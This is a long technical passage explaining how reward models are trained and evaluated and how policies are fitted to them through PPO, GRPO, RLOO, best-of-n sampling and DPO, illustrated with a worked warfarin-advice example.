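The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 2 into 88%.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the loss on one pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

The gradient of this loss widens the gap with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen:

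| Gap Δ | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Force on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

So confident mistakes move the model a lot, and pairs it already gets right barely move it.

Suppose annotators compare a long answer with a short one in 100 similar cases and pick the long one 73 times. The fitted gap between the two answers' reward scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. At that gap, each of the 73 labels for the long answer has a loss of 0.31 and a gradient of magnitude 0.27 that widens the gap, while each of the other 27 has a loss of 1.31 and a gradient of magnitude 0.73 that narrows it. Each group's gradients total about 20, so they cancel and the gap stops changing. The average loss is 0.58, and further training can't lower it because the annotators disagreed.

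If a pair has a single label and the dataset contains nothing similar, no other data limits the gap between the scores of its two responses. The gap keeps growing for as long as training continues, which is one reason developers usually go through the data only once.

### Training on soft labels

A soft label splits the loss between the two outcomes. If *p* is the labelled probability that the first answer is better, and Δ is now the first answer's score minus the second's, then

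$$L = -p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \ln(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$$

Training now pushes the gap in proportion to *p* − σ(Δ), which is zero when the prediction matches the label. With the judge's earlier soft label of 0.625 in favour of answer 3, the gap between answers 3 and 2 would stop changing at ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, so answer 3 would still score slightly above the correct warning. If the developer rounds the label to 1, the prediction can never quite match it, and training keeps pushing the gap wider.

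This protection depends on accurate probabilities. If a judge reports 0.99 for nearly every pair, the reward model is trained towards a reward gap of 4.6 each time. Human soft labels are more trustworthy but expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating *p* for one pair to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 97 people if opinion is evenly split and 35 if it splits nine to one.

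### What a single scale leaves out

Adding the same number to the scores of two answers to a prompt doesn't change the gap between them, and the number can be different for every prompt. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference data therefore can't identify one correct set of scores. A score of zero doesn't mark the border between acceptable and unacceptable answers. If an answer to the warfarin question scores 3 and a requested poem scores 1, the medical answer isn't necessarily better. A developer who wants to block every answer below some threshold needs other data to set it, such as ratings of single answers.

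On a single scale, the gaps between scores also have to add up. If answer 2 beats answer 3 by 1, and answer 3 beats the refusal in answer 1 by 1, then answer 2 must beat answer 1 by 2, which means winning 88% of the time. Real votes may not fit this pattern. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers 2, 3, 1, another third rank them 3, 1, 2, and the rest rank them 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer 2 to 3, two thirds prefer 3 to 1, and two thirds prefer 1 to 2. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

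The loss also treats each label as independent, but the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine outputs are not independent. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and divided their total loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine didn't count 36 times.

Disagreement between groups does more damage because the fitted gap doesn't show it. In the earlier example, 80% of younger annotators but only 30% of older ones preferred the short warfarin warning to a longer version. Fitting the groups separately gives gaps of 1.39 for the younger group and −0.85 for the older one. Pooling them in equal numbers gives the short version 55% of the vote and a gap of 0.20, which describes neither group and looks the same as mild indifference. The mix of annotators can also change the sign. If 70% had been older, the short version would have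 won only 45% of the vote, the gap would have been −0.20, and the policy would have learned to favor the longer version.

### Which model to start from

A reward model usually takes a prompt and answer as input and combines the numbers in the last token's internal representation (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B) into one score. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey for statisticians that if the rest of the network is held fixed, training on preference labels is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' representations. Training normally updates the whole network, but the comparison explains why the starting checkpoint matters so much. If the checkpoint contains no information about how warfarin interacts with painkillers, training on a few thousand preference labels is unlikely to add it.

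In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models in a controlled setup and found that they can inherit strengths from the models they are built on. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which was itself good at maths, judged maths better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The choice of preference dataset also affected what the reward models did well. Skywork's dataset helped with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, while Tülu's helped with factual accuracy. For every starting model, a mixture of the two did better on average than either alone. Eight of the eighteen best models had made a second pass through the data, so a second pass did no general harm.

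They also found that the policy and the reward model should share a lineage. When they trained a Tülu policy against reward models that started from Llama Instruct, the policy often failed to improve, even when those reward models had top benchmark scores. The practical advice is to apply a good reward model's training recipe to one's own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model called POLAR. It first learns to tell whether two answers to a prompt came from the same language model, which needs no annotators, and then trains on human rankings. The 7-billion-parameter version beat a 72-billion-parameter reward model by 5.8 points on average in preference tests. However, POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so someone has to supply a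 good answer to a prompt before the model can score others.

Larger reward models are generally better, but the gains shrink as size increases. On RewardBench 2, a test described below, the Skywork project's Qwen3-based models scored 61.3 with 0.6 billion parameters, 68.3 with 1.7 billion, 75.5 with 4 billion and 78.2 with 8 billion. Better data can make up for a large difference in size. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 70.9, almost level with the 71.2 of the project's previous 27-billion-parameter model, which was trained without the large dataset that people and models checked together.

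### Removing weak and contradictory pairs

Lin and colleagues tested a simple filter. They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's dialogue data, measured the size of the gap it gave each pair, and trained a new one on the pairs with the widest gaps. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' answers with the chosen answers in the test set:

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps |
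|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best results came from keeping between 40% and 60% of the data. These results slightly overstate the method's benefit, because each is the best of several settings on the same test. But the filtered data beat a random subset of equal size at nearly every setting.

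The filter uses only the size of the gap between the two scores, not its direction. It removes pairs that the first model scores about equally, but it keeps a mislabelled pair if that model scores the rejected answer much higher. Finding those mislabelled pairs requires the signed margin and someone to check the label. The filter can also remove pairs a developer needs. If the first model scores answers 2 and 3 about equally, it has missed the false sentence about food, and a pharmacist should check that pair before anyone deletes it.

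Another option is to keep every pair but require a wider score gap where annotators had a stronger preference. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin inside the loss, so a pair rated 5 and 2 needed a score gap of 3 to get the same loss as a pair with no margin and a gap of 0. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues compared several 27-billion-parameter models with altered losses against the original model, which still had the best average. This result covers only one family of models, but it suggests trying to improve the labels before changing the loss.

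### One score or several

A single reward model trained on mixed data learns whatever trade-off its annotators made between safety and helpfulness. With a separate model for each, the developer can choose how much each score counts toward the total, as with UltraFeedback's separate ratings. The developer needs to test this weighting on real pairs of responses, because the two models' scales aren't comparable. Careless labels shrink the gaps between the scores a model learns to give, so the model with the noisier annotators has less influence on the total.

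For reasoning problems, reward models can also score parts of an answer. An outcome reward model is trained on individual answers marked right or wrong, rather than on pairs, and predicts at each token the probability that the answer will be correct. A process reward model labels each reasoning step as incorrect, neutral or correct. This could reveal a bad step behind a correct conclusion, which an ordinary reward model's single score would hide, but someone has to label the steps in the training data.

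### A scoring model or a judge that reasons

A *generative reward model* writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. It can be a general model prompted to act as a judge or a model trained for the job. Lambert says such models tend to do worse than trained scoring models on reward-model benchmarks, though they are easier to set up. Recent results are closer. In *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scoring model averaged 85.6 over three benchmarks, and Qwen3.5 27B, prompted as an ordinary judge, averaged 83.9.

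The paper's own system, also called Skill-RM, raised the same Qwen judge's average to 86.2. It gives the judge a short procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists and code checkers, which the judge opens only when needed. Pasting these resources into the prompt lowered the average to 81.0, so how they were organised mattered more than their content. References and constraints specific to each question raised the average to 89.1.

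The difference is much larger when a prompt contains several explicit requirements. On a test that compares a model's ranking of answers with the correct ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the Skywork model scored 0.13, the plain Qwen judge 0.41 and Skill-RM 0.52. A scoring model reads an answer once and cannot work through a list of requirements. But it is far faster, so it remains attractive for scoring every answer a policy writes.

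### Calling the judge only when the reward model is uncertain

The scheme that Xu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference combines the two during policy training. It uses a *pairwise* reward model, which reads two answers together and directly outputs the gap in reward between them. This avoids the arbitrary offset in separate scores, which might differ between two copies of a reward model and make them appear uncertain when they agree on the gap.

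A pair can be uncertain because people would split on it, or because it resembles nothing in the training data. A judge can't do much about a split, so the scheme measures unfamiliarity:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here φ is a list of features computed from the pair, and λ sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The matrix Σ is small in directions where the training data had many examples and large where it had few. A familiar pair has a *u* close to 1. During training, the process runs as follows:

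1. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model estimates a gap and a *u* for every pair.
2. If *u* is below a threshold such as 1.3, the gap stands.
3. If *u* is above it, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and returns a win, a loss or a tie. The code converts a win or loss into a large gap and a tie into zero.
4. Each answer's average gap over the other three determines how strongly training reinforces it.

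The reward model had learned from only 6,766 pairs, so it had plenty to be uncertain about. This table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of resistance to style, when the judge received the most unfamiliar pairs or the same number at random:

| Share of pairs judged | Most unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
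| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Judging 44% of the pairs took a little over half as long as judging all of them. Most of the gain came from code and from maths, where the score rose from 59.5% to 83.5%. The safety score rose by only 1.5 points, from an already high 91.2%.

The trained policies improved less. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge, a large reasoning model, took more than 21,000 calls and raised the policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark only slightly, from 28.1% with no judge to 29.8%. With random routing, the win rate was 28.5%.

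Like RLTHF, the scheme can miss mistakes that follow a familiar pattern. If the training data contained thousands of pages like answer 3, its *u* will be low and the scheme will not send the pair to the judge.

### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

The basic test is to set aside some preference pairs and count how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Xu and colleagues' model was right on 79% of 352 such pairs, and a standard version without the uncertainty measure was right on 80%.

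The maximum is well below 100% because the test labels contain mistakes. If independent slips explain all the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers, each was right about 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match only 84% of their labels. A model that matches 72% is better than it sounds. If it picks the truly better answer with probability *q*, it matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong:

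$$0.84\,q + 0.16\,(1 - q) = 0.72$$

This gives a *q* of about 0.82. At the 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, the ceiling drops to about 76%.

A reward model can exceed this ceiling by learning the annotators' habits. If most of them mistakenly prefer answer 3, a model that makes the same mistake will score higher on the held-out pairs than one that takes warfarin into account. More pairs from the same annotators can't reveal this problem, so developers also need tests whose correct answers come from another source.

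The sizes of the score gaps are worth checking as well as the order of the scores. When the scores of two held-out answers differ by about 1, labelers should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident and its scores exaggerate small differences.

### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used public test of reward models. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and each comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. Within about a year, the best open models scored around 95%.

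Liu and colleagues found that RewardBench scores overstated how much reward models had improved. They compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes did not change. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a starting model or very similar training data, so the leaderboard was much less varied than the number of entries suggested. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

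RewardBench 2, from 2025, is harder. Each question outside the Ties category has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat all three wrong answers only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has trained on them. This table gives the scores that Malik and colleagues list for the leading scoring model and for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge:

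| Category | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Skywork V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot invented or wrong facts | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Check rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Pick the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer refusing or complying, as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
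| Focus | 495 | Reject answers that drift off topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties category tests the gaps between a reward model's scores for different answers. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, the model should score "red" and "green" above "brown", and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gap between the two right ones. Otherwise, training will mainly teach the policy to prefer "red" to "green".

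In June 2026 Chen and colleagues reported an average of 85.0 for Skill-RM, or 86.0 with resources specific to each question. Their comparison left out the strongest commercial models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well the best available judge would do.

A developer should look at the category closest to the intended use and at how its answers were labeled. For factuality, two language models classified each answer, and Malik and colleagues kept the answers on which both models agreed, with spot checks. If both models had accepted the claim that food makes ibuprofen safe to take with warfarin, the benchmark would count answer 3 as accurate.

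### Tests that control for style

RM-Bench separates content from presentation. Its builders had a language model rewrite each answer, so that every correct and incorrect answer exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, in three groups:

- In *easy* pairs, the correct answer is in the more elaborate style.
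- In *normal* pairs, the styles match.
- In *hard* pairs, the wrong answer is in the more elaborate style, as with answers 2 and 3.

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on easy, normal and hard pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a standard preference dataset and measured 87.6% accuracy on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones, where style and correctness conflict. The accuracy on hard pairs is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 66.9%.

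Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, a small bias that reward models then amplify. To correct it, they use a method called *patterning*. They first estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on easy, normal and hard pairs. They then choose weights that should raise accuracy on hard pairs in exchange for lower accuracy on easy ones, and retrain on the same pairs.

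Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on easy pairs fell by 14.0, leaving the overall score about the same. The drop on easy pairs matters little if the old model had got them right by giving higher scores to responses with headings. But the targets for the weights came from RM-Bench, so it isn't an independent test of the result. On RewardBench 2, which is independent, the model's score fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed version of the method raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. The first version also made the model worse at recognising safe requests that deserve an answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could trace most of this decline to a small class of training examples.

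Any developer can run a smaller version of the test. For the warfarin question, the developer would rewrite answer 2 with headings and several paragraphs, cut answer 3 to two sentences while keeping its false claim, and score all four. If the ranking follows the format, the reward model hasn't learned to detect the error.

### Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The average accuracy of the chosen answers correlated strongly with RewardBench 2 scores, at 0.87. They then trained policies with 17 reward models. Among the reward models that suited the policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies. A low score was a useful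 sign that a reward model would produce a poor policy, but above a moderate level, higher scores made little difference.

Part of the explanation may be the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt, which accuracy doesn't measure. Razin and colleagues (2025), whose work Malik and colleagues summarise, found that this variance also affects training. Suppose the policy produces all three warfarin answers, and two reward models both rank them correctly. One gives answers 2, 3 and 1 scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the other gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The two models are equally accurate, but policy training typically reinforces an answer according to how far its score is above the average, which is 1.5 for answer 2 under the first model and 0.01 under the second. The second model's signal is 150 times weaker, so the penalty for moving away from the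 reference model can easily outweigh it.

Multiplying every score by 150 would restore the signal here, but it would also magnify any random error in the scores. It wouldn't help where the reward model gives two very different answers the same score. The spread of scores also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates refusals from long pages provides a strong signal while the policy still writes both. Once the policy writes only long pages, some with the false claim about food and some without, the same reward model may score them all alike. The developer should score several fresh answers to each prompt before training, and again as the policy changes, and check the spread of the scores as well as their order.

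## Fitting the policy to the reward

Policy training has to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely, while keeping the policy close enough to the reference model for the scores to stay meaningful. A single objective expresses both aims. It has an exact solution, so we can describe the policy that training aims for before considering any algorithm.

### The objective and its exact solution

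For a prompt *x*, the developer wants the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

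This is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the penalty as a form of regularisation, which statisticians usually use to avoid trusting a noisy estimate too much.

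Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a solution that was already known, and Lambert derives it in full. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit in one sum. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} \right]$$

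Now define a new set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bracket then equals ln(π/π\*) − ln *Z*, and the sum equals the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus ln *Z*. *Z* doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is π\*, which is each of the reference model's probabilities multiplied by the exponential of reward over β and divided by *Z*.

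### Three answers worked by hand

Suppose the reference model gives only the three warfarin answers, with probabilities 0.5 for the refusal, 0.3 for the short correct warning and 0.2 for the long page with the false assurance. Suppose the reward model learned from a judge that preferred long pages, so it scores the answers 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

At β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. They add up to 2.79, and dividing by that total gives the policy in the third row:

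| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average reward by 0.41 and nearly triples the divergence. At β = 1, always giving answer 3 would give a reward of 2 minus a divergence penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. This is lower than the reference model's 0.70 and the solution's 1.03.

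Answer 2 scores above the reference model's average, but its probability falls when β is 1 or lower. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln *Z*, which is 1.03 at β = 1. Here the refusal and the correct warning both lose probability to the dangerous page. The optimisation worked correctly, and the fault is in the reward. The next section covers how real quality changes as β falls.

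### Why training has to sample

With three answers, *Z* takes a few seconds to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *Z* is a sum over 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The formula also gives probabilities for whole answers, whereas a language model picks one token at a time. Following π\* exactly would require computing, at each token, how well every possible continuation would score.

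So developers improve the policy in small steps, using answers it actually writes. The calculation rests on an identity from calculus. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and therefore

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so sampling those answers gives an estimate of it. Here *R* is the penalised reward, *r* − β ln(π/π_ref). The penalty depends on the policy, but the extra term this produces averages to zero. Methods that follow this estimate are called *policy gradient* methods.

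### One training step

Here is one step on the warfarin prompt, starting from the reference model:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes four answers: two refusals, one short warning and one long page.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives them 0, 0, 1 and 2. The code subtracts the KL penalty, which is zero at this point because the policy and the reference model are still identical.
3. **Subtract a baseline.** The average reward is 0.75, which leaves −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. These differences are the *advantages*.
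4. **Update.** The optimiser changes the network's weights to make every token of the short warning and the long page slightly more probable, and every token of the refusals slightly less probable. The size of the push is proportional to the advantage.

The baseline doesn't change the direction of the update on average, but it removes a lot of noise. Suppose the reward model added 10 to every score. Without a baseline, the update would push up all four answers, refusals included, with weights between 10 and 12. Over enough samples the errors would cancel, because probabilities must add up to 1, but each batch would mostly reinforce whatever the policy happened to write.

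As training makes answer 3 more likely, the penalty on it grows. When its probability reaches 0.40, double the reference model's, its penalised reward at β = 1 has dropped from 2 to 2 − ln 2, or 1.31. At the exact solution, all three answers have the same penalised reward of 1.03, so none has an advantage over the others and, on average, training stops changing the policy.

In this simple version, every token in an answer receives the same training signal, so the false sentence about food receives +1.25 along with the true sentence about bleeding. The policy can learn to drop the false sentence and keep the true one only if it also samples answers without the false sentence and the reward model scores those answers higher.

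### What PPO adds

Writing answers is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch, typically between one and four. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, corrects for this and limits how far each batch can move the policy. For each token, it computes a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With advantage *A*, it then maximises

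$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a token had probability 0.20 when the policy sampled it, and ε = 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.24 and is flat above that, so the token contributes no gradient there. If its advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once the probability drops below 0.16. Clipping doesn't block corrections, because a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen still gets the full gradient towards a higher probability.

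PPO also replaces the simple baseline with a *value model*, another copy of the language model that predicts the final reward from the tokens so far. Suppose that for answer 3 it predicts 0.75 at the start and 1.60 after the headings and the account of how each drug works, and the final reward is 2. The opening tokens then share an advantage of 0.85, and the later ones share 0.40. The total is still 1.25, as before, but more of it goes to the tokens that raised the prediction.

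That precision takes a lot of memory, because PPO keeps four large models running: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. The value model also has to learn to predict the policy's scores, and Lambert says researchers have not settled on the best way to train it. They often start it from the reward model, as they did for InstructGPT and Tülu 3.

### Replacing the value model with a group average

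If the policy writes several answers to each prompt, their average reward is already a reasonable baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

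For the four warfarin samples, the answer 3 baseline under RLOO is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, so its advantage is 1.67. For GRPO, the squared differences from the mean of 0.75 average 0.69, so the standard deviation is 0.83 and the advantage of answer 3 is 1.25/0.83, or 1.51:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
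| Refusal | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Short warning | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Long page | 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

Each value in the RLOO column is 4/3 of the plain difference, and Lambert shows that for *G* answers the factor is *G*/(*G* − 1). Since a constant factor only changes the step size, leaving an answer out of its own baseline makes little practical difference. As normally used, GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward.

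Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. GRPO gives the same advantages, 1.22, 0 and −1.22, to both sets of scores in the previous section, the widely spread 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the nearly equal 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. This amplifies a useful signal if the small gaps are real, but noise if they aren't. With pass-or-fail rewards, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. A passing answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but 1 if half of them pass. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to remove this bias. Lambert points out that this weakens the signal from hard problems that the policy has only just begun to solve.

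The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all have the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Computation spent on prompts that are too easy or too hard is therefore wasted. Before training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues had the starting model answer each prompt eight times and removed prompts it solved more than five times. During training, their code discards groups with identical rewards and draws new ones until the batch is full.

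Two implementation details affect answer length. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token counts less in a long answer than in a short one, and long bad answers are penalized less per token. Weighting all tokens in the batch equally, as Olmo 3 does, removes this effect. The other detail is how to score answers cut off at the length limit. A reward model trained on complete answers can give a truncated one almost any score, so Lambert advises scoring only the answers that end naturally and giving the others a fixed penalty.

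Newer variants change the clipping. Under PPO and GRPO, a rare token can leave the permitted range after one step and stop contributing, even if it begins the crucial part of an answer. CISPO clips the weight on each token but keeps its gradient, so every token still contributes. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer because the reward also applies to the whole answer. Both came from organisations training very large models, where single-token ratios are unstable, so smaller projects may gain little from them.

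### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model requires no policy training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the reference model writes *n* answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. With four samples for the warfarin prompt, the user sees the long page if at least one sample is the long page, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. The user sees a refusal only if all four samples are refusals, which has probability 0.06. The probability of any other answer is the remaining 0.35.

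Best-of-4 has an average reward of 1.53 and a KL divergence of 0.56 from the reference model. The exact solution with the same divergence has an average reward of 1.55, so in this example best-of-4 is almost as efficient as perfect training. However, it takes four times as much computation to produce each answer. Best-of-n is a good test to run before policy training because it takes only an afternoon. If people don't prefer the highest-scoring of 16 answers to a random one, training against the same reward model is unlikely to help.

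*Rejection sampling* makes the improvement permanent by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers. Llama 2's developers and others used it, and Lambert reports that successful versions sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, keeping the five best answers overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. Keeping the best answer to each prompt is safer because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. As a control, Lambert's companion code fine-tunes a second model on randomly chosen answers to show how much the reward model contributed.

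### Deriving DPO

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by solving the exact solution for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Any policy can therefore be read as the ideal policy for some reward. The troublesome *Z* is still there, but the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves

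$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The three-answer example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the solution raised answer 3 from 0.20 to 0.53 and took answer 2 from 0.30 to 0.29. The logs of those ratios are 0.97 and −0.03, and the difference is 1, exactly the gap between their rewards.

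Training needs only the two models' probabilities for each answer, so it runs much like supervised fine-tuning. The developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory. Each pair's gradient raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

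### How DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios, and there is more than one way to widen it. Suppose a pharmacist has labelled answer 2 as chosen and answer 3 as rejected, and training at β = 1 changes the policy like this:

| | Before | After | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, not in the pair | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
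| Answer 2, chosen | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| Answer 3, rejected | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.61 |

The gap is −0.22 + 1.61, or 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. This is a success by DPO's measure, and the policy gives the dangerous page far less often. But it also gives the correct warning less often, and the probability lost by both has gone to the useless refusal, which no annotator preferred to anything.

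Lambert calls this *preference displacement* and describes it as common in practice. Both answers' probabilities fall, but the rejected answer's falls further. Two answers to the same question share many words and phrases, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. Other answers gain the lost probability, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. Lambert adds that the practical effects of displacement are still poorly understood. A developer should at least log the chosen answers' probabilities as well as the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and read fresh samples from the policy, because the loss curve looks normal whether or not displacement occurs.

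Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. Conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong, IPO stops the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers from growing without limit, and SimPO drops the reference model and averages log probabilities over an answer's length. Lambert judges that the choice among them matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Fixed pairs or fresh answers

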